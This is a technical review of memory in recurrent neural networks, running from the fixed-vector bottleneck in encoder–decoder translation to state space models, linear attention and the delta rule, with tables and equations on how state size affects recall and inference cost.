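The storage diagnosis came from machine translation. In an encoder–decoder, one recurrent network reads the source sentence and compresses it into a vector of fixed length, and another writes the translation from that vector. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation*, trained such a model, with 1,000 gated units, to translate English into French. They compared it with Moses, a conventional system that translates phrase by phrase. The scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100:

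| System | All test sentences | Sentences of 10–20 words |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder–decoder | 13.92 | 20.99 |
| Encoder–decoder, no unknown words | 23.45 | 27.03 |
| Moses | 33.30 | 32.00 |

The encoder–decoder did much worse than before when longer sentences were included, while Moses did not. Cho and colleagues wrote that the most obvious explanation was that the vector "does not have enough capacity to encode a long sentence". Twenty years earlier, their co-author Yoshua Bengio had co-written the paper that attributed the difficulty with long-term memory to gradient descent.

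The scores could also have other causes. Among sentences without unknown words, the gap between the two columns is half as large, though those sentences were probably also shorter on average. The model had trained only on sentences of up to 30 words, although Cho and colleagues saw a similar trend after training on sentences of up to 50. A model with a very different encoder of 2,000 units also did worse on long sentences, which led them to suspect the decoder, but that model had received about a third as many training updates.

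A companion paper, *Overcoming the Curse of Sentence Length for Neural Machine Translation* (2014), attributes poor translation of long sentences to both the scarcity of long training sentences and the fixed-length vector. Splitting long sentences into clauses and translating each clause separately improved the results, which is consistent with either explanation.

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, removed the single vector. Their encoder keeps a vector for every source word. Before writing each output word, the decoder compares its own state with these vectors and reads a weighted average of them, in an early form of attention. They trained models with and without it on the same data:

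| Longest training sentence | Fixed vector | With attention |
|---|---|---|
| 30 words | 13.93 | 21.50 |
| 50 words | 17.82 | 26.75 |

The attention model trained on sentences of up to 50 words showed no decline even on sentences of 50 words or more. This result became the best-known evidence that the fixed vector was a bottleneck, but the experiment can't separate two effects of attention. Attention gives the decoder a memory that grows with the sentence, and it lets the error travel from an output word to the source words without passing through dozens of recurrent steps. Training on longer sentences also raised the fixed-vector model's score by almost four points without any change to its state.

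The counting argument does not explain the failures either. With the 30,000-word vocabulary of these models, specifying 50 words takes about 740 bits, and a state of 1,000 32-bit numbers has 32,000 bits. A storage limit is more plausible if capacity is measured in numbers rather than bits. Cho and colleagues represented each word by 620 numbers, and Collins and colleagues measured a capacity of one number per unit. At that rate, 1,000 units could return fewer than two word vectors in full. The encoder had to learn a far more compact code, so its practical capacity depended on how well it was trained.

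### Reversing the source sentence

Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, used a translation LSTM with four layers of 1,000 cells, which encoded each source sentence in a fixed-size state of 8,000 numbers. Reversing the word order of the source sentences raised BLEU from 25.9 to 30.6 and lowered perplexity from 5.8 to 4.7. The improvement extended to long sentences, which the model translated with little trouble.

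Reversing the source sentence doesn't change the size of the state, the content of the sentence, or the average distance between a word and its translation. If a 20-word sentence is translated into 20 words in the same order, each word is 20 steps from its translation. After reversal, the distances are 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 39, which still average 20. But the first few words are now very close to their translations. Sutskever and colleagues believe these short dependencies give training a place to start, though they say they have no complete explanation.

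Each extra layer reduced perplexity by nearly 10%, possibly because of the larger state. *Deep Recurrent Models with Fast-Forward Connections for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) found that a deeper model without attention beat a shallower one at nearly all sentence lengths, but fell behind a deep model with attention on long sentences. Better training had not closed the whole gap, and limited storage may explain part of the rest.

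### Reading the past out of the state

A more direct way to study storage is to try to recover old inputs from a trained network's state. Koppula, Sim and Chin (2018), in *Understanding Recurrent Neural State Using Memory Signatures*, froze LSTMs and GRUs that had learned to predict the next character of newspaper text. For each delay, they then trained a separate decoder to identify, from the state, the character the network had read that many steps earlier. The decoders' accuracies across all delays form the network's memory signature.

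Increasing the state from 80 units to 640 let it hold significantly more decodable information about the history and reduced perplexity by 15%. But the number of recurrent weights grows with the square of the number of units, so the largest network had about 64 times as many as the smallest, and the extra weights could account for the lower perplexity.

History that can be decoded from a network's state is also not always useful for prediction. In one GRU, the state kept a relatively strong record of the letter q, which the network predicted poorly, and a weaker record of y, which it predicted well. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018) found that LSTM language models used about 200 tokens of context for prediction, whatever the size of the model. A larger state could thus retain more without making the network use context from further back.

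### Long memory makes the weights sensitive

By the late 2010s, many researchers assumed that a network could learn long-term dependencies once its gradients neither vanished nor exploded. *On the Curse of Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) connected long memory itself with slow training. Zucchet and Orvieto use the same name, the curse of memory, for a problem that remains when gradients are well behaved. They explain it with one linear unit:

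h_{t+1} = λ h_t + x_{t+1}

Here λ is a weight between 0 and 1. The derivative between two states k steps apart is λ^k, which cannot explode, and at λ = 0.999 it is still 0.90 after 100 steps. But λ acts at every step, so a change in it alters the whole history in the state. The derivative of h_t with respect to λ is

x_{t−1} + 2λ x_{t−2} + 3λ² x_{t−3} + …

An input from k steps ago has passed through λ k times and therefore contributes k terms' worth of change. If the inputs are independent with variance 1, the mean squares of the state and of this derivative are

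E[h²] = 1 / (1 − λ²)

E[(dh/dλ)²] = (1 + λ²) / (1 − λ²)³

The derivative grows much faster than the state as λ approaches 1. The table gives the square roots of these averages, and the last column shows the derivative after two corrections:

| λ | Size of state | Size of derivative | Change in state if λ moves by 0.0001 | Corrected derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 16 | 0.07% | 0.67 |
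| 0.99 | 7.1 | 501 | 0.7% | 0.70 |
| 0.999 | 22 | 15,800 | 7% | 0.71 |

Inputs that resemble their neighbours make the hidden state even more sensitive to λ. With a constant input of 1 and λ = 0.99, the derivative is 10,000 instead of 501. The error surface then has a narrow valley around the right λ and is nearly flat further away. A learning rate low enough to stay in the valley hardly changes the less sensitive weights.

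One correction multiplies the inputs by √(1 − λ²), which keeps the size of the state constant. The other trains a number ν in place of λ, with λ = exp(−exp(ν)), so that equal steps in ν produce smaller steps in λ as λ approaches 1. Together they make the derivative in the table almost independent of λ. The table treats the scaling factor as fixed during differentiation. Both corrections work less well when successive inputs are correlated.

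In a network with a full recurrent matrix, the sensitivity comes from the eigenvalues, and every entry of the matrix normally affects all of them. An orthogonal matrix prevents vanishing and exploding gradients but can still have this sensitivity. If the matrix is diagonal, each weight controls one eigenvalue, and the sensitivity is concentrated in a few weights. Adam, a common training method that adapts the step size for each weight, can then take small steps for those weights and larger ones for the rest.

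Zucchet and Orvieto tested this by training networks to imitate a random linear network with a state of 10 numbers. The trained networks had 64 units, more than enough to hold the same information. Those with a full matrix increasingly failed as the target network's memory grew longer. Linear recurrent units, which have a diagonal matrix and both corrections, did much better with about a tenth of the parameters. Most of the improvement came from restricting the full matrix to small blocks along its diagonal, even though this slightly reduces what the network can express.

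Zucchet and Orvieto's analysis gives another reason for the success of the LSTM and GRU. The logistic function in a forget gate has a similar effect to training ν instead of λ, and an input gate can scale down the inputs as the memory lengthens. When they lengthened the memory of GRUs at the start of training on text, the size of the gradients stayed constant.

The theory covers training, not memory capacity. Its exact results are for linear units with no connections between them. For such units, it implies that a larger state can make learning harder. With more units, the eigenvalues lie closer together, their effects on the error become entangled, and separate step sizes for each weight help less.

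## How do newer recurrent models enlarge and organise the state?

Since about 2019, designers of recurrent models have made the new state a linear function of the old one, with decay rates that let information and gradients fade slowly. This mainly addresses the problem of learning long-term dependencies described in 1994. To increase storage, they have also turned the state from a vector into a matrix, which can make it hundreds of times larger for few extra parameters.

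### Describing the past with a curve

Aaron Voelker, Ivana Kajić and Chris Eliasmith introduced the Legendre Memory Unit (LMU) in 2019. Its state is a set of coefficients describing a curve fitted to a recent window of input, say the last 1,000 steps. A straight line takes two coefficients, a parabola takes three, and each further coefficient adds finer detail. A fixed matrix updates the coefficients as the window slides forward, without revisiting earlier inputs. The number of coefficients needed depends on how much detail the window contains, which doesn't necessarily grow with the number of steps. Voelker and colleagues reported that the LMU handled dependencies of 100,000 steps with few state variables.

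HiPPO, a 2020 method by Albert Gu, Tri Dao and colleagues, derives such updates for several ways of weighting the past. One version fits a curve to the whole history instead of a window. With a single coefficient, this is the running average:

m_t = m_{t−1} + (x_t − m_{t−1}) / t

A second coefficient records the overall slope of the history, a third the bend, and so on. For the running average, the derivative of the state at step t with respect to the state at step s is s/t, so the gradient no longer fades exponentially. Between step 10 and step 1,000 the derivative falls to 0.01, whereas for a unit that keeps 99% of its content at each step it would fall to 0.00005. However, the same few coefficients have to describe an ever longer history, so each part of it is recorded in less detail.

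In both methods the designers derive the transition mathematically, so gradient descent only has to learn what to feed into the memory and how to read it. It doesn't have to learn how to store information, which Bengio and colleagues had found hard for gradient descent to learn.

### Decay factors just below 1

S4, the structured state space model of Gu, Karan Goel and Christopher Ré, starts from HiPPO's matrix and then trains it. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, write its step as

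h_t = Ā h_{t−1} + B̄ x_t

y_t = C h_t

where Ā = exp(ΔA). The matrix A sets the decay in continuous time, and Δ is the amount of time that one input represents. Later versions use a diagonal A, so each number in the state has its own decay factor. In one standard starting point, the diagonal entries of A are −1, −2, −3 and so on, and Δ lies between 0.001 and 0.1. With 16 numbers per input channel, the factors then range from 0.999 for the slowest number to 0.20 for the fastest. S4 drops HiPPO's division by t, so its memory does fade exponentially, but the slowest numbers still keep 37% of an input after 1,000 steps.

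In 2023 Antonio Orvieto and colleagues showed that the HiPPO matrix was not essential. Their Linear Recurrent Unit (LRU) starts with eigenvalues drawn at random from a ring just inside the unit circle in the complex plane. At each step, these eigenvalues slightly shrink and rotate the components of the state. The LRU keeps their magnitudes below 1 throughout training, so the recurrence cannot explode. It also includes the two corrections that Zucchet and Orvieto analysed, which stop a long memory from making the model too sensitive to changes in its weights.

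None of these units latches, because without input the state of a linear unit with a factor λ below 1 drifts towards zero, its only resting value. The 1994 theorem still applies, since the derivative over k steps is λ^k, which tends to zero. But λ^k is also the share of an old input that remains in the state, so the memory and its training signal shrink at the same rate. After 20 steps, a linear unit with λ = 0.999 retains 98% of an old input and has a derivative of 0.98, whereas the one-neuron latch with w = 1.25 still holds its bit intact but has a derivative of only 0.00007.

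Like the LSTM's memory cell, such a unit does not correct disturbances, so it needs another way to block unwanted inputs or keep them separate from what it has stored.

### Training without going step by step

A linear recurrence has a practical advantage over a tanh network, because a computer can work on all its time steps at once. Take a unit that follows h_t = a_t h_{t−1} + b_t. Two steps in a row amount to one step of the same kind:

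h_2 = (a_2 a_1) h_0 + (a_2 b_1 + b_2)

If every a is 0.5 and the inputs b are 1, 0, 0 and 1, the first two steps combine into "multiply by 0.25 and add 0.5", and the last two into "multiply by 0.25 and add 1". A computer can work out both pairs at the same time. Combining the results gives "multiply by 0.0625 and add 1.125", so a unit that starts at zero ends at 1.125, the same value it would reach by running the steps in order. For 1,024 steps, this takes ten rounds, plus about ten more to compute the intermediate states. This method, called a parallel scan, doesn't work for a tanh network, because two tanh steps don't combine into one. Models that use the scan put their non-linear functions between layers instead.

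If the factors are the same at every step, as in S4, the output can also be computed as a convolution, a fixed weighted sum of past inputs with weights CB̄, CĀB̄, CĀ²B̄ and so on. Computers have fast methods for convolutions, and Gu and Dao point out that a convolution also avoids writing out the state for every time step. This let S4 and its relatives use states 10 to 100 times larger than those of traditional recurrent networks without becoming slower to train.

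### From attention to a matrix state

The matrix state came from an attempt to make attention cheaper. Softmax attention weights each stored token j in proportion to exp(q·k_j/√D), for a query q and keys k_j of width D. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, replace this score with φ(q)·φ(k_j), where φ is a fixed function that turns a query or key into a vector of positive numbers. The output is then

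Σ_j [φ(q)·φ(k_j)] v_j / Σ_j φ(q)·φ(k_j)

The query is the same in every term, so it can move outside the sum. The top line becomes φ(q)ᵀ times the matrix

Σ_j φ(k_j) v_jᵀ

in which each entry is a sum of products of one key number and one value number. The matrix doesn't depend on the query. The model can therefore build it up as it reads and discard each token afterwards. Later models usually drop φ and the denominator, as *FG²-GDN* (2026) explains, which leaves

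S_t = S_{t−1} + k_t v_tᵀ

o_t = S_tᵀ q_t

This is the simplest form of linear attention. It has no decay, so the derivative of each state with respect to the previous one is 1, and the gradient does not fade along this path.

The fixed-size matrix cannot reproduce softmax attention exactly. Katharopoulos and colleagues note that a feature map φ matching the exponential score would need infinitely many entries. Matching a squared dot product takes D² entries, where D is the length of a key. With keys and values of 64 numbers each, that would increase the state from 4,096 numbers to 262,144 without adding any weights.

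### Why the matrix is cheap in parameters

The number of entries in a matrix state is the key width times the value width. If both are 128, the state has 16,384 entries, exactly enough to hold a separate 128-number value for each of 128 mutually orthogonal keys.

The weights produce only the vectors, so their number grows with the sum of the two widths. *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (2026) lists the weights in a typical layer. If the widths are d_k and d_v and the layer's input has width h, each head has h × d_k weights each for queries and keys, h × d_v each for values and the output, and h for the strength of each write. For h = 2,048 and both widths at 128, this comes to about 1.05 million weights and 128 × 128 = 16,384 state numbers. Doubling both widths roughly doubles the weights and quadruples the state.

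A designer can enlarge the state while keeping the number of weights almost the same by using fewer, wider heads. Replacing sixteen heads of width 128 with eight of width 256 doubles the state from 262,144 numbers to 524,288. StateX, covered in the next section, makes this kind of change to models that have already been trained.

In the Mamba family, many channels share the equivalent of the key, and enlarging it also takes few weights for each number added to the state. In a Mamba-2 layer with an input width of 2,048, doubling the key width from 64 to 128 adds 262,144 numbers to the state and about 262,144 weights, or one weight per number. In the tanh network with 1,000 units and 100 inputs, adding one unit, which is one number in the state, takes about 2,100 weights.

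### Gates that depend on the input

S4 applies the same update to every token, so it cannot store a useful token and ignore the next one. Mamba makes Δ, B and C depend on the current token. Gu and Dao prove that with one state number per channel and simple parameter settings, this update reduces to the gated unit that passed the Flagged-1-Bit test. In the general model, Δ acts as the gate. If A is −1, a token with Δ = 0.001 leaves 99.9% of the state in place and adds almost nothing to it, while a token with Δ = 5 replaces more than 99% of the state with its own input.

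Gu and Dao tested the change on selective copying, in which the tokens to remember appear at random positions among irrelevant ones. Replacing the S4 layer with a gated one, with the rest of the network unchanged, raised accuracy from 18.3% to 97.0%. They also trained a two-layer Mamba on sequences of 256 tokens to recall which token had followed a particular earlier token. It still answered perfectly on sequences of more than a million tokens. Each answer is one of 16 symbols, or four bits, so the test measures little beyond how long the model can retain information.

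A model with gates that change at every step cannot use a convolution, so Mamba trains with a parallel scan. This works because the gates depend only on the layer's input. In an LSTM, the gates also depend on the previous output, so step 499 must finish before the gate for step 500 can be computed. *SDG* (2026) notes that current linear models also predict their gates from the tokens without using the state. What such a layer keeps therefore cannot depend directly on what its state already contains.

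Mamba-2 simplifies the gate to a single factor α_t for a whole head:

S_t = α_t S_{t−1} + k_t v_tᵀ

*Transformers are SSMs* (2024), which introduced Mamba-2, shows that this form of state space model and a form of attention compute the same thing. Mamba-2 applies one decay factor, α, to a head's whole state matrix, while gated linear attention, by Songlin Yang and colleagues, gives each row its own factor. Forgetting makes room for new information, but a single factor weakens everything stored in the head. At α = 0.99, a fact from 100 tokens ago has fallen to 37% of its original strength, whether or not anything has replaced it.

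Matrix states are too large for a scan to write one out for every token, so models that use them train in chunks. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) uses chunks of 64 tokens. Inside a chunk, the layer compares tokens directly, much as attention does, and it passes a state only from one chunk to the next. A training text of 4,096 tokens therefore takes 64 sequential steps instead of 4,096.

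### Interference, and writing only the correction

Linear attention returns exact values only if the keys are at right angles. For example, a head with keys of two numbers and values of one number has a state of two numbers. Suppose it stores the value 1 with the key (1, 0), then the value 1 again with the key (0.6, 0.8), which also has length 1. Multiplying each key by its value and adding the results gives the state (1.6, 0.8). Reading with either key returns 1.6 instead of 1, because the keys have a dot product of 0.6 and each reading therefore includes 60% of the other value.

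The error in a retrieved value grows with the number of stored pairs. If the keys point in random directions and the values are 1 or −1, then n other pairs add an error with a standard deviation of about √(n/d_k), where d_k is the key width. With a key width of 128, the standard deviation is about 0.5 for 32 other pairs and about 1, as large as the value itself, for 128.

The delta rule reduces this interference by reading before it writes. Imanol Schlag, Kazuki Irie and Jürgen Schmidhuber brought it into linear attention in 2021. The layer looks up what the state currently returns for the new key and adds only the difference:

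S_t = S_{t−1} + β_t k_t (v_t − S_{t−1}ᵀ k_t)ᵀ

The write strength β_t is between 0 and 1, and the layer scales keys to length 1. When β_t = 1, reading the state with the new key just after the write returns exactly the new value.

In the example, the state after the first pair is (1, 0). The second key already returns 0.6, so the layer writes only the missing 0.4, and the state becomes (1.24, 0.32). The second key then returns exactly 1, and the first returns 1.24.

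If the second value is −1 instead, the second key still returns 0.6 at first, and the correction is −1.6. The state becomes (0.04, −1.28). All four cases are:

| Values written | Update | Older key returns | Newer key returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, then 1 | Linear attention | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 1, then 1 | Delta rule | 1.24 | 1 |
| 1, then −1 | Linear attention | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| 1, then −1 | Delta rule | 0.04 | −1 |

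When two similar keys store opposite values, the delta rule returns the newer value exactly and almost erases the older one. This is useful when a text updates a fact. For example, if 1 and then −1 are written under the same key, linear attention returns 0, while the delta rule returns −1. It is harmful when two facts have similar keys and both still matter.

A state of two numbers can hold both pairs, since (1, −2) returns 1 for the first key and −1 for the second. The older value is lost here because a single pass of the delta rule does not reach that state. If the layer reads the two pairs a second time, the answer for the first key rises from 0.04 to 0.65, and further passes bring it closer to 1.

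The layer multiplies the old state by 1 − β_t along the direction of the new key and leaves it unchanged in all perpendicular directions. The gradient passing back through the update is scaled in the same way, so it fades only where the layer overwrites old content.

### Combining decay with correction

The delta rule removes old content only when a related key arrives. Gated DeltaNet, by Yang, Jan Kautz and Ali Hatamizadeh, adds Mamba-2's decay so that the model can also clear a whole head's state, for instance when the subject changes. In *Kimi Linear* (2025), Zhang, Lin and colleagues present Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which gives each key channel its own decay. The layer can then preserve some features while quickly forgetting others, as *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains.

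Both still use the single number β_t to decide how much old content to erase and how much new content to write. Gated DeltaNet-2 separates these with an erase gate b_t for the key channels and a write gate w_t for the value channels. Leaving out the time subscripts and writing S for the old state, D for a diagonal matrix of decay factors and ⊙ for multiplication entry by entry, the updates are:

| Model | New state |
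|---|---|
| Linear attention | S + k vᵀ |
| Mamba-2 | α S + k vᵀ |
| Gated linear attention | D S + k vᵀ |
| DeltaNet | (I − β k kᵀ) S + β k vᵀ |
| Gated DeltaNet | α (I − β k kᵀ) S + β k vᵀ |
| Kimi Delta Attention | (I − β k kᵀ) D S + β k vᵀ |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | (I − k (b ⊙ k)ᵀ) D S + k (w ⊙ v)ᵀ |

Every line is linear in S, so all of these models can train in chunks.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues measured the correction's effect by training a version of their 1.3-billion-parameter model without it. The two versions had the same state size, number of parameters and training data. In each test, the model had to retrieve a fact hidden in long filler text. The correction clearly improved recall from a state of fixed size. Accuracy rose from 85.4% to 93.0% on one test, from 72.1% to 89.8% on a second and from 30.9% to 37.8% on a third, where several similar facts competed. However, these results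 come from single training runs, and the newest update is not always the most accurate. On the second test at twice the length, Gated DeltaNet-2 scored only 31.8%, compared with 60.6% for Gated DeltaNet.

Developers now use these updates at very large scale. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, as essentially a production version of the 48-billion-parameter Kimi Linear.

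### How large the states are

The main recurrent states in one layer of several models compare as follows:

| Model | Parameters | Arrangement | Numbers per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 1.4 billion | 4,096 channels × 16 | 65,536 |
| Mamba-2 and Mamba-3, as tested by Hatamizadeh and colleagues | 1.3 billion | 4,096 channels × 64 | 262,144 |
| Gated DeltaNet, KDA and Gated DeltaNet-2 | 1.3 billion | 16 heads × 128 × 128 | 262,144 |
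| Mamba-3, in its developers' main tests | 1.5 billion | 4,096 channels × 128 | 524,288 |

The last row comes from *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026). The model has 24 such layers, so its state holds 12.6 million numbers in all, compared with 3.1 million across the 48 layers of the Mamba in the first row. These counts leave out small extras, such as the previous token's key and value, which Mamba-3 also carries forward.

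Comparisons between these designs depend on the models' settings. Hatamizadeh and colleagues gave every model the same amount of state per layer, which is a fair way to compare update rules but left Mamba-3 with half the state per layer that its developers normally give it.

### A large state that cannot keep track of one bit

A large state does not help if the update cannot make the change a task requires. In the 1994 parity task, the answer is a single bit that flips at every 1. Lahoti and colleagues trained models on sequences of up to 160 symbols and tested them on sequences of 256. Mamba-2 did no better than guessing, while Mamba-3 was always right.

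Mamba-2 can only multiply its old state by a positive factor, so it cannot flip a sign. Mamba-3 rotates pairs of numbers in its state by an angle that depends on the token. It can solve parity by rotating half a turn at every 1, which flips the sign. Without these rotations, Mamba-3 failed at parity, as Mamba-2 did. Delta-rule models can also flip a sign if β is allowed to reach 2, because 1 − β is then −1. A Gated DeltaNet with this wider range of β also solved parity.

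Like other linear steps, a rotation doesn't correct errors. If a model learns a turn of 179 degrees instead of 180 for each 1, the error reaches a quarter turn after ninety 1s, and the answer is unreadable.

Models still make many errors on harder versions of the task. Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained models to follow a sequence of reorderings of a few objects over 128 steps, then tested them over 512. Three objects have six possible arrangements, and Gated DeltaNet-2 scored 74.2% with the wider range and 18.3%, close to chance, without it. Five objects have 120 arrangements, and the best model scored 2.8%, even though storing an arrangement takes only about seven bits and the model's state had room for far more.

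### Memories that train while they read

The delta rule is also exactly one step of gradient descent, with learning rate β, on the squared error ½‖Sᵀk − v‖², where S is the weight matrix of a linear network meant to map keys to values and (k, v) is the current pair. The state is therefore itself a model, which trains on the text as it comes in. Researchers call this test-time training because it happens after ordinary training has finished.

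In 2024 Yu Sun and colleagues replaced the matrix with a small neural network whose weights are the hidden state. Each new token changes these weights by gradient descent. For keys and values of 64 numbers, a matrix holds 4,096 numbers, while a network with one hidden layer four times as wide holds 32,768, plus 320 bias terms. Ordinary training learns the network's starting weights, so a larger state here requires more parameters.

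Titans, which Ali Behrouz, Peilin Zhong and Vahab Mirrokni introduced at the end of 2024, adds momentum, a running average of recent gradients, and a gate that shrinks old weights. A surprising token produces a large gradient, and momentum lets it influence what the memory stores over the next few tokens. The model must also carry one momentum value per weight from step to step, so a memory with 32,768 weights has a state of 65,536 numbers.

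A non-linear network used as the recurrent state can in principle store associations that a matrix of the same size cannot, but how much it stores in practice is less certain. Collins and colleagues measured five bits per parameter in networks trained on the same data many times, whereas such a state usually gets one small update per token.

These updates are also harder to run in parallel, because each gradient depends on the weights produced by the previous token's update. Sun and colleagues therefore compute the gradients for a group of 16 tokens from the same starting weights. Within a group, the update for one token cannot correct for what the other tokens write. If the two pairs from the interference example fall in the same group, a linear memory with a learning rate of 1 returns 1.6 for both, as linear attention does.

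### What a larger state costs

During training, the main difficulty is storing states for the backward pass. One layer of the 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba would produce 134 million state numbers for a text of 2,048 tokens, 16 times as many as the inputs to its recurrence. Gu and Dao avoid storing them all by keeping the current state in the processor's small, fast memory, writing out only the results, and recomputing the states when the backward pass needs them.

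To generate each token, the processor has to read the whole state and write it back. Lahoti and colleagues calculate that Mamba does about 2.5 arithmetic operations for each byte it moves, while an H100, a common AI processor, can do about 295 per byte in matrix multiplication. The arithmetic units are therefore idle most of the time, and speed depends on how fast the processor can move the state.

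*STEPQuant* (2026) points out that each user's text also needs its own state, which has to stay in memory between tokens. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Mamba-3 at 16 bits per number, the state takes 25 megabytes. Producing one more token for each of 128 texts at once means moving about 6.4 gigabytes of state, more than twice the 3 gigabytes of model weights, which all the texts share.

Lahoti and colleagues timed the recurrent step for 128 texts on an H100 at two state sizes, using 16-bit numbers. "State dimension" here is the key width:

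| Model | State dimension 64 | State dimension 128 | Increase in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 0.127 ms | 0.203 ms | 60% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 0.176 ms | 0.257 ms | 46% |
| Mamba-3 | 0.110 ms | 0.156 ms | 42% |
| Mamba-3, four writes per token | 0.137 ms | 0.179 ms | 31% |

Doubling the state dimension did not double the time, partly because each step has some fixed overhead. The last row shows a variant that uses the idle arithmetic units. For each token, it adds four key–value products instead of one to a state of the same size. In the 1.5-billion-parameter models, this lowered perplexity from 10.35 to 10.24, but training took up to twice as long.

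On long texts, a model with a fixed state is still much faster than one with a key-value cache. Lahoti and colleagues measured the time to read a text and then generate the same number of tokens, again for 128 texts at once. At 512 tokens, Mamba-3 and a Transformer with about 1 billion parameters both took around 4.4 seconds. At 16,384 tokens, Mamba-3 took 141 seconds and the Transformer about 977. They scaled up the Transformer's time from a smaller batch because the full batch did not fit in memory.

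## Does recall grow with state size in trained models?

When a model is trained directly on recall, the number of facts it can return grows roughly in proportion to the size of its state. That number is still only a small fraction of what the counting limit allows, and in some training runs the model makes no use of the extra state. Enlarging a language model's state also improves its recall, but usually by less.

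### A test with many questions

Most of this evidence comes from multi-query associative recall (MQAR). The model reads a list of key-value pairs and then meets some of the keys again. Each time, it must give the value that went with the key. In this example the keys are letters, the values are digits and a dot is filler:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
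| Input | A | 6 | B | 3 | C | 7 | · | B | · | C | A |
| Correct output | | | | | | | | 3 | | 7 | 6 |

Only the outputs at the repeated keys count. Each sequence pairs keys and values at random, so a model can't store the answers in its weights. Testing several keys also prevents it from succeeding by remembering only one pair.

Simran Arora and colleagues introduced the test in their 2023 paper *Zoology* to study why efficient language models recall earlier text less well than Transformers. In 2024 they varied the state size of a design called Based and found that larger states improved recall but slowed text generation. Later work has expressed this trend as a formula.

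### How a trained Mamba finds the answer

Koren and colleagues looked inside Mamba models trained on MQAR. They simplified the model until only linear attention and a convolution remained. The convolution is a short filter that mixes each token with the one before it. In the example above, such a layer handles the pair B 3 in four steps:

1. At the 3, the convolution supplies both the 3 and the B before it.
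2. The layer turns B into a key vector of N numbers and 3 into a value vector of D numbers, and adds their product to the state.
3. When B returns as a query, the layer turns it into the same N numbers and multiplies the state by them. The result is the vector for 3 plus interference from the other pairs.
4. The output layer compares this result with the vector of every token in the vocabulary and picks the best match.

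One-layer models were trained on 16 key-value pairs, with a vocabulary of 128 tokens, to find out which parts of Mamba are needed for recall. Accuracy stayed at 100% as the decay, the output gate and a non-linear function were removed one after another and the convolution was shortened from four tokens to two. Removing the convolution entirely reduced accuracy to 6%, or about one in sixteen. The state still contained the sixteen values, but the model could no longer match them to their keys, so it could only guess among them.

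Koren and colleagues describe the state as a hash table. An ordinary hash table computes a storage address from the key, so a small table can handle a very large number of possible keys. A table with a separate row and column for every token would need V² entries, or about a million for a vocabulary of 1,024. The trained layer needs far fewer because it compresses each token into a short vector. The compression is linear and spreads each pair over the whole state instead of giving it one slot, so two keys never collide completely, but every stored pair interferes slightly with every other.

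Finding this circuit in a trained model requires care because training can produce a rotated version of the same weights that behaves identically. Koren and colleagues therefore examined products of weight matrices that do not change under such rotations. In the simplified model, these products matched the predicted pattern almost exactly. The layer compared the query with the stored keys, returned the stored values, and did almost nothing else. The state had looked like a random matrix, but when they projected it back onto the vocabulary, it became a table with large entries at the pairs in the input.

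### The law and how well it predicts

Interference between stored pairs determines how much state this circuit needs. If all the vectors have length 1 and point in random directions, two different keys have a dot product of about 1/√N, and two different values have one of about 1/√D. Each unrelated pair therefore randomly raises or lowers a wrong token's score by about 1/√(ND). With F pairs, these errors add up to about √(F/(ND)), while the right token scores about 1.

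The output layer has to rank the right token above all the others. The largest of V random errors is about √(2 ln V) times their typical size, which leads to the condition for 50% accuracy given earlier:

ND = 2F ln V

Doubling the number of facts doubles the state needed, as does squaring the vocabulary size, for instance from 1,000 tokens to a million. This scaling depends on errors of opposite sign cancelling. If all the errors had the same sign, the state size ND would have to grow with the square of the number of facts.

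Koren and colleagues tested a more exact version of the earlier formula:

accuracy ≈ Φ(√(ND / (aF + N)) − √(2 ln V))

The constant a is 1 for a single query and about 5/4 for MQAR, where further queries add to the interference. For simplified models trained with hundreds of combinations of D and N, the accuracies plotted against the first square root lay close to the single curve that the formula predicts.

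The full Mamba, with its gates and non-linear functions, followed a curve of the same shape. It did somewhat better than the simplified model, and Koren and colleagues had to set a to about 5/8 to match the data. For the full model, the formula therefore predicts how recall changes with size but not the exact level of recall.

In a larger-scale test, the formula underestimated how much accuracy falls as the vocabulary grows. With D = 150 and N = 75, it predicts that accuracy on 250 pairs will fall from 95% to 77% as the vocabulary grows from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. Measured in the units in which the formula predicts a straight-line decline, the actual declines were 18% to 56% steeper than predicted, depending on the length of the input.

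Each of these accuracies is the best of several training runs with different random starts. Koren and colleagues chose this measure because they wanted to know whether a model of a given size can solve the task, not how often training finds the solution. Their law therefore describes capacity, and an average run may fall short of it.

Extra layers help by adding state. One layer with N = 12, two with N = 6, three with N = 4 and four with N = 3 all reached about 38% on the same MQAR task. Depth itself helps when a key appears again with a new value and the model must return the latest one. A single linear layer adds the new value to the old ones, so with two values per key it is right about half the time. With two layers, the first can read the stored value and the second can write only the difference between that and the new value, much as the delta rule does within one layer.

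### One answer for every 32 numbers

In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026), Lindqvist and Orvieto measured the same relationship in linear attention and its descendants. They used a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, half of them keys and half values. The basic model had four heads, each with a 16 by 16 matrix, so its state size S was 1,024 numbers. They trained it on 12.8 million sequences.

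As the list of pairs grew, the number the models recalled correctly levelled off at about 32. Repeating the test with plain linear attention and DeltaNet at state sizes of 256 and 4,096, with the number of pairs scaled to match, gave about S/32 correct pairs each time, where S is the state size. These counts come from lists longer than S/32 pairs, so they don't show that either model recalled a list of S/32 pairs perfectly. Accuracy fell smoothly as the list grew, as expected if interference causes the errors.

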